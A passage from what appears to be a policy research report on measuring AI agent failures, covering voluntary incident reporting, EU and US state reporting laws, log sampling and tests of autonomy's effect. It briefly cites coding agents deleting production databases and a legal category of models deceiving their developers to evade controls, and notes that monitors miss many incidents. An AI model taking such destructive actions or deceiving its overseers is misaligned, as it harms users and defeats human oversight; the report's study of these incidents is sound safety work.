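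Adjusting for capability is harder, because people tend to give newer, more capable models longer tasks and more freedom. The best way to do it is to compare incidents that involve the same model version at different levels of autonomy, which is one reason every incident report should include the exact version. A statistical model could then also adjust for the agent's permissions and the value of what it was working on.

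If every unattended agent runs the newest model and every supervised one runs an older model, statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the model. Researchers would have to run older models unattended and newer ones under close supervision.

### Why voluntary reports cannot give a rate

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has collected voluntary reports of safety problems from pilots, controllers and others for half a century. It protects their identities and offers them limited immunity from penalties. The system is often held up as a model for other industries, but the FAA warns that the system's data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends".

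The number of reports depends on how many failures happen and what share of them people report, and nobody knows that share. If reports double, there could be twice as many failures, or people could be twice as likely to report them. The FAA also notes that how serious an event seems may influence whether somebody reports it, which can distort measurements of severity. Suppose 10 severe and 100 mild failures happen every year, and companies report all the severe ones but only 10 of the mild ones. Half of the reports are then severe. If companies start to report 50 of the mild failures, the severe share drops to 17%, and failures appear to be getting milder.

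A better-designed survey may not produce a usable rate either. NASA also surveyed pilots to track safety incidents, and *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) describes a review which concluded that nobody should use that survey to measure rates or trends.

Voluntary reports are still useful for finding hazards. One report of an access token that can delete every database is enough to justify changing the token, however often such failures occur.

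### What mandatory reporting will supply

Several laws now require, or soon will require, companies to report AI incidents above a severity threshold. These reports can help measure the worst failures but not ordinary ones.

| Law | What companies must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, within 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products |
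| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in digital products, with a first warning within 24 hours | Since September 11, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | January 1, 2027 |

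The Article 73 dates are the postponed ones given by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The delay allows time to prepare technical standards and support measures (Mayer Brown, 2026). Sidhu and colleagues describe the deadlines under Article 73 and the contents of the two state laws. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) covers the second EU law, and its *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's date.

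Article 73 will probably miss most coding agents, since few of them are high-risk systems. The European Commission's draft guidance lists early warning to the authorities as its first objective, and early warning doesn't require a complete count of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also find that the Commission's approach to recording who was affected focuses narrowly on users. A form like that could miss harm to people who aren't users, such as the rental companies' customers. The OECD's proposed form covers a wider range of victims and includes a question about how autonomous the system was.

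The two state laws set a much higher threshold for reporting. Their definition covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It also covers cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS would not qualify, and neither would most chatbot harms unless they were shown to fit one of these categories. The state reports may therefore contain only a few cases a year, all of them severe.

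The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products and already applies, but it concerns product security, so an agent deleting a database with a valid key might not count as a security incident.

Even a legal duty to report incidents leaves companies room for judgment. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the AI Act may not have required one of OpenAI's reports. A cautious company could file several reports where a less cautious one files none. The number of recorded incidents will also jump when each duty takes effect, so any trend has to be measured from after that date.

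Mandatory reports could still be useful for the largest losses. Edwards and colleagues were able to test for a trend among large breaches using only events above a fixed size, and a legal reporting threshold that stays the same for years would allow a similar test for AI failures. But researchers would also need to know how much people had used the systems, and incident reports don't include that information.

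### Sampling the runs in which nothing went wrong

The best source for typical failures would be a random sample of runs from companies' logs, read by outside reviewers. The reviewers would examine every run that a company's monitor had flagged, plus perhaps one in 1,000 of the rest. Each failure among the unflagged runs would count as 1,000 failures. Including unflagged runs matters because monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

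This design provides counts of both failures and runs, so it can produce a failure rate. It needs access that only the developers can grant, and users' private data would have to be protected. It would also miss harms that leave no trace in the log, such as harm a person does to themselves or others after talking with a chatbot. Evidence of those harms would still have to come from courts, coroners and families.

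### Which results would settle each claim

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The worst incident is getting worse | Failures above a fixed high threshold make up a growing share of all failures over several years | That share stays flat, and records arrive about as often as the number of failures predicts |
| The typical incident is getting worse | Median realized harm rises in random samples of runs, within the same kinds of harm | The median stays flat or falls in samples large enough to detect a doubling |
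| Harm per unit of use is growing | Realized harm per run rises for similar users and tasks | Harm per run stays flat or falls, even if total harm grows |
| Autonomy is the cause | Removing approval steps raises harm per run when the model, task and permissions stay the same | Harm per run changes with the model or the permissions but hardly at all with approval |

The test in the first row is stricter than the claim itself. If wider use alone led to an incident worse than any before it, that incident would still matter to its victims and to insurers, but it wouldn't show that the systems fail any differently.

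A small study that finds no difference would not count against any of these claims. With 40 failures a year, a study would usually miss even a doubling of the median loss. Researchers should therefore publish the smallest change they could have detected along with the result.

Three of the four claims depend on logs that companies hold or on reporting duties that have barely begun. The approval experiment depends on neither, so a government institute or a university with access to a capable model could run it now.
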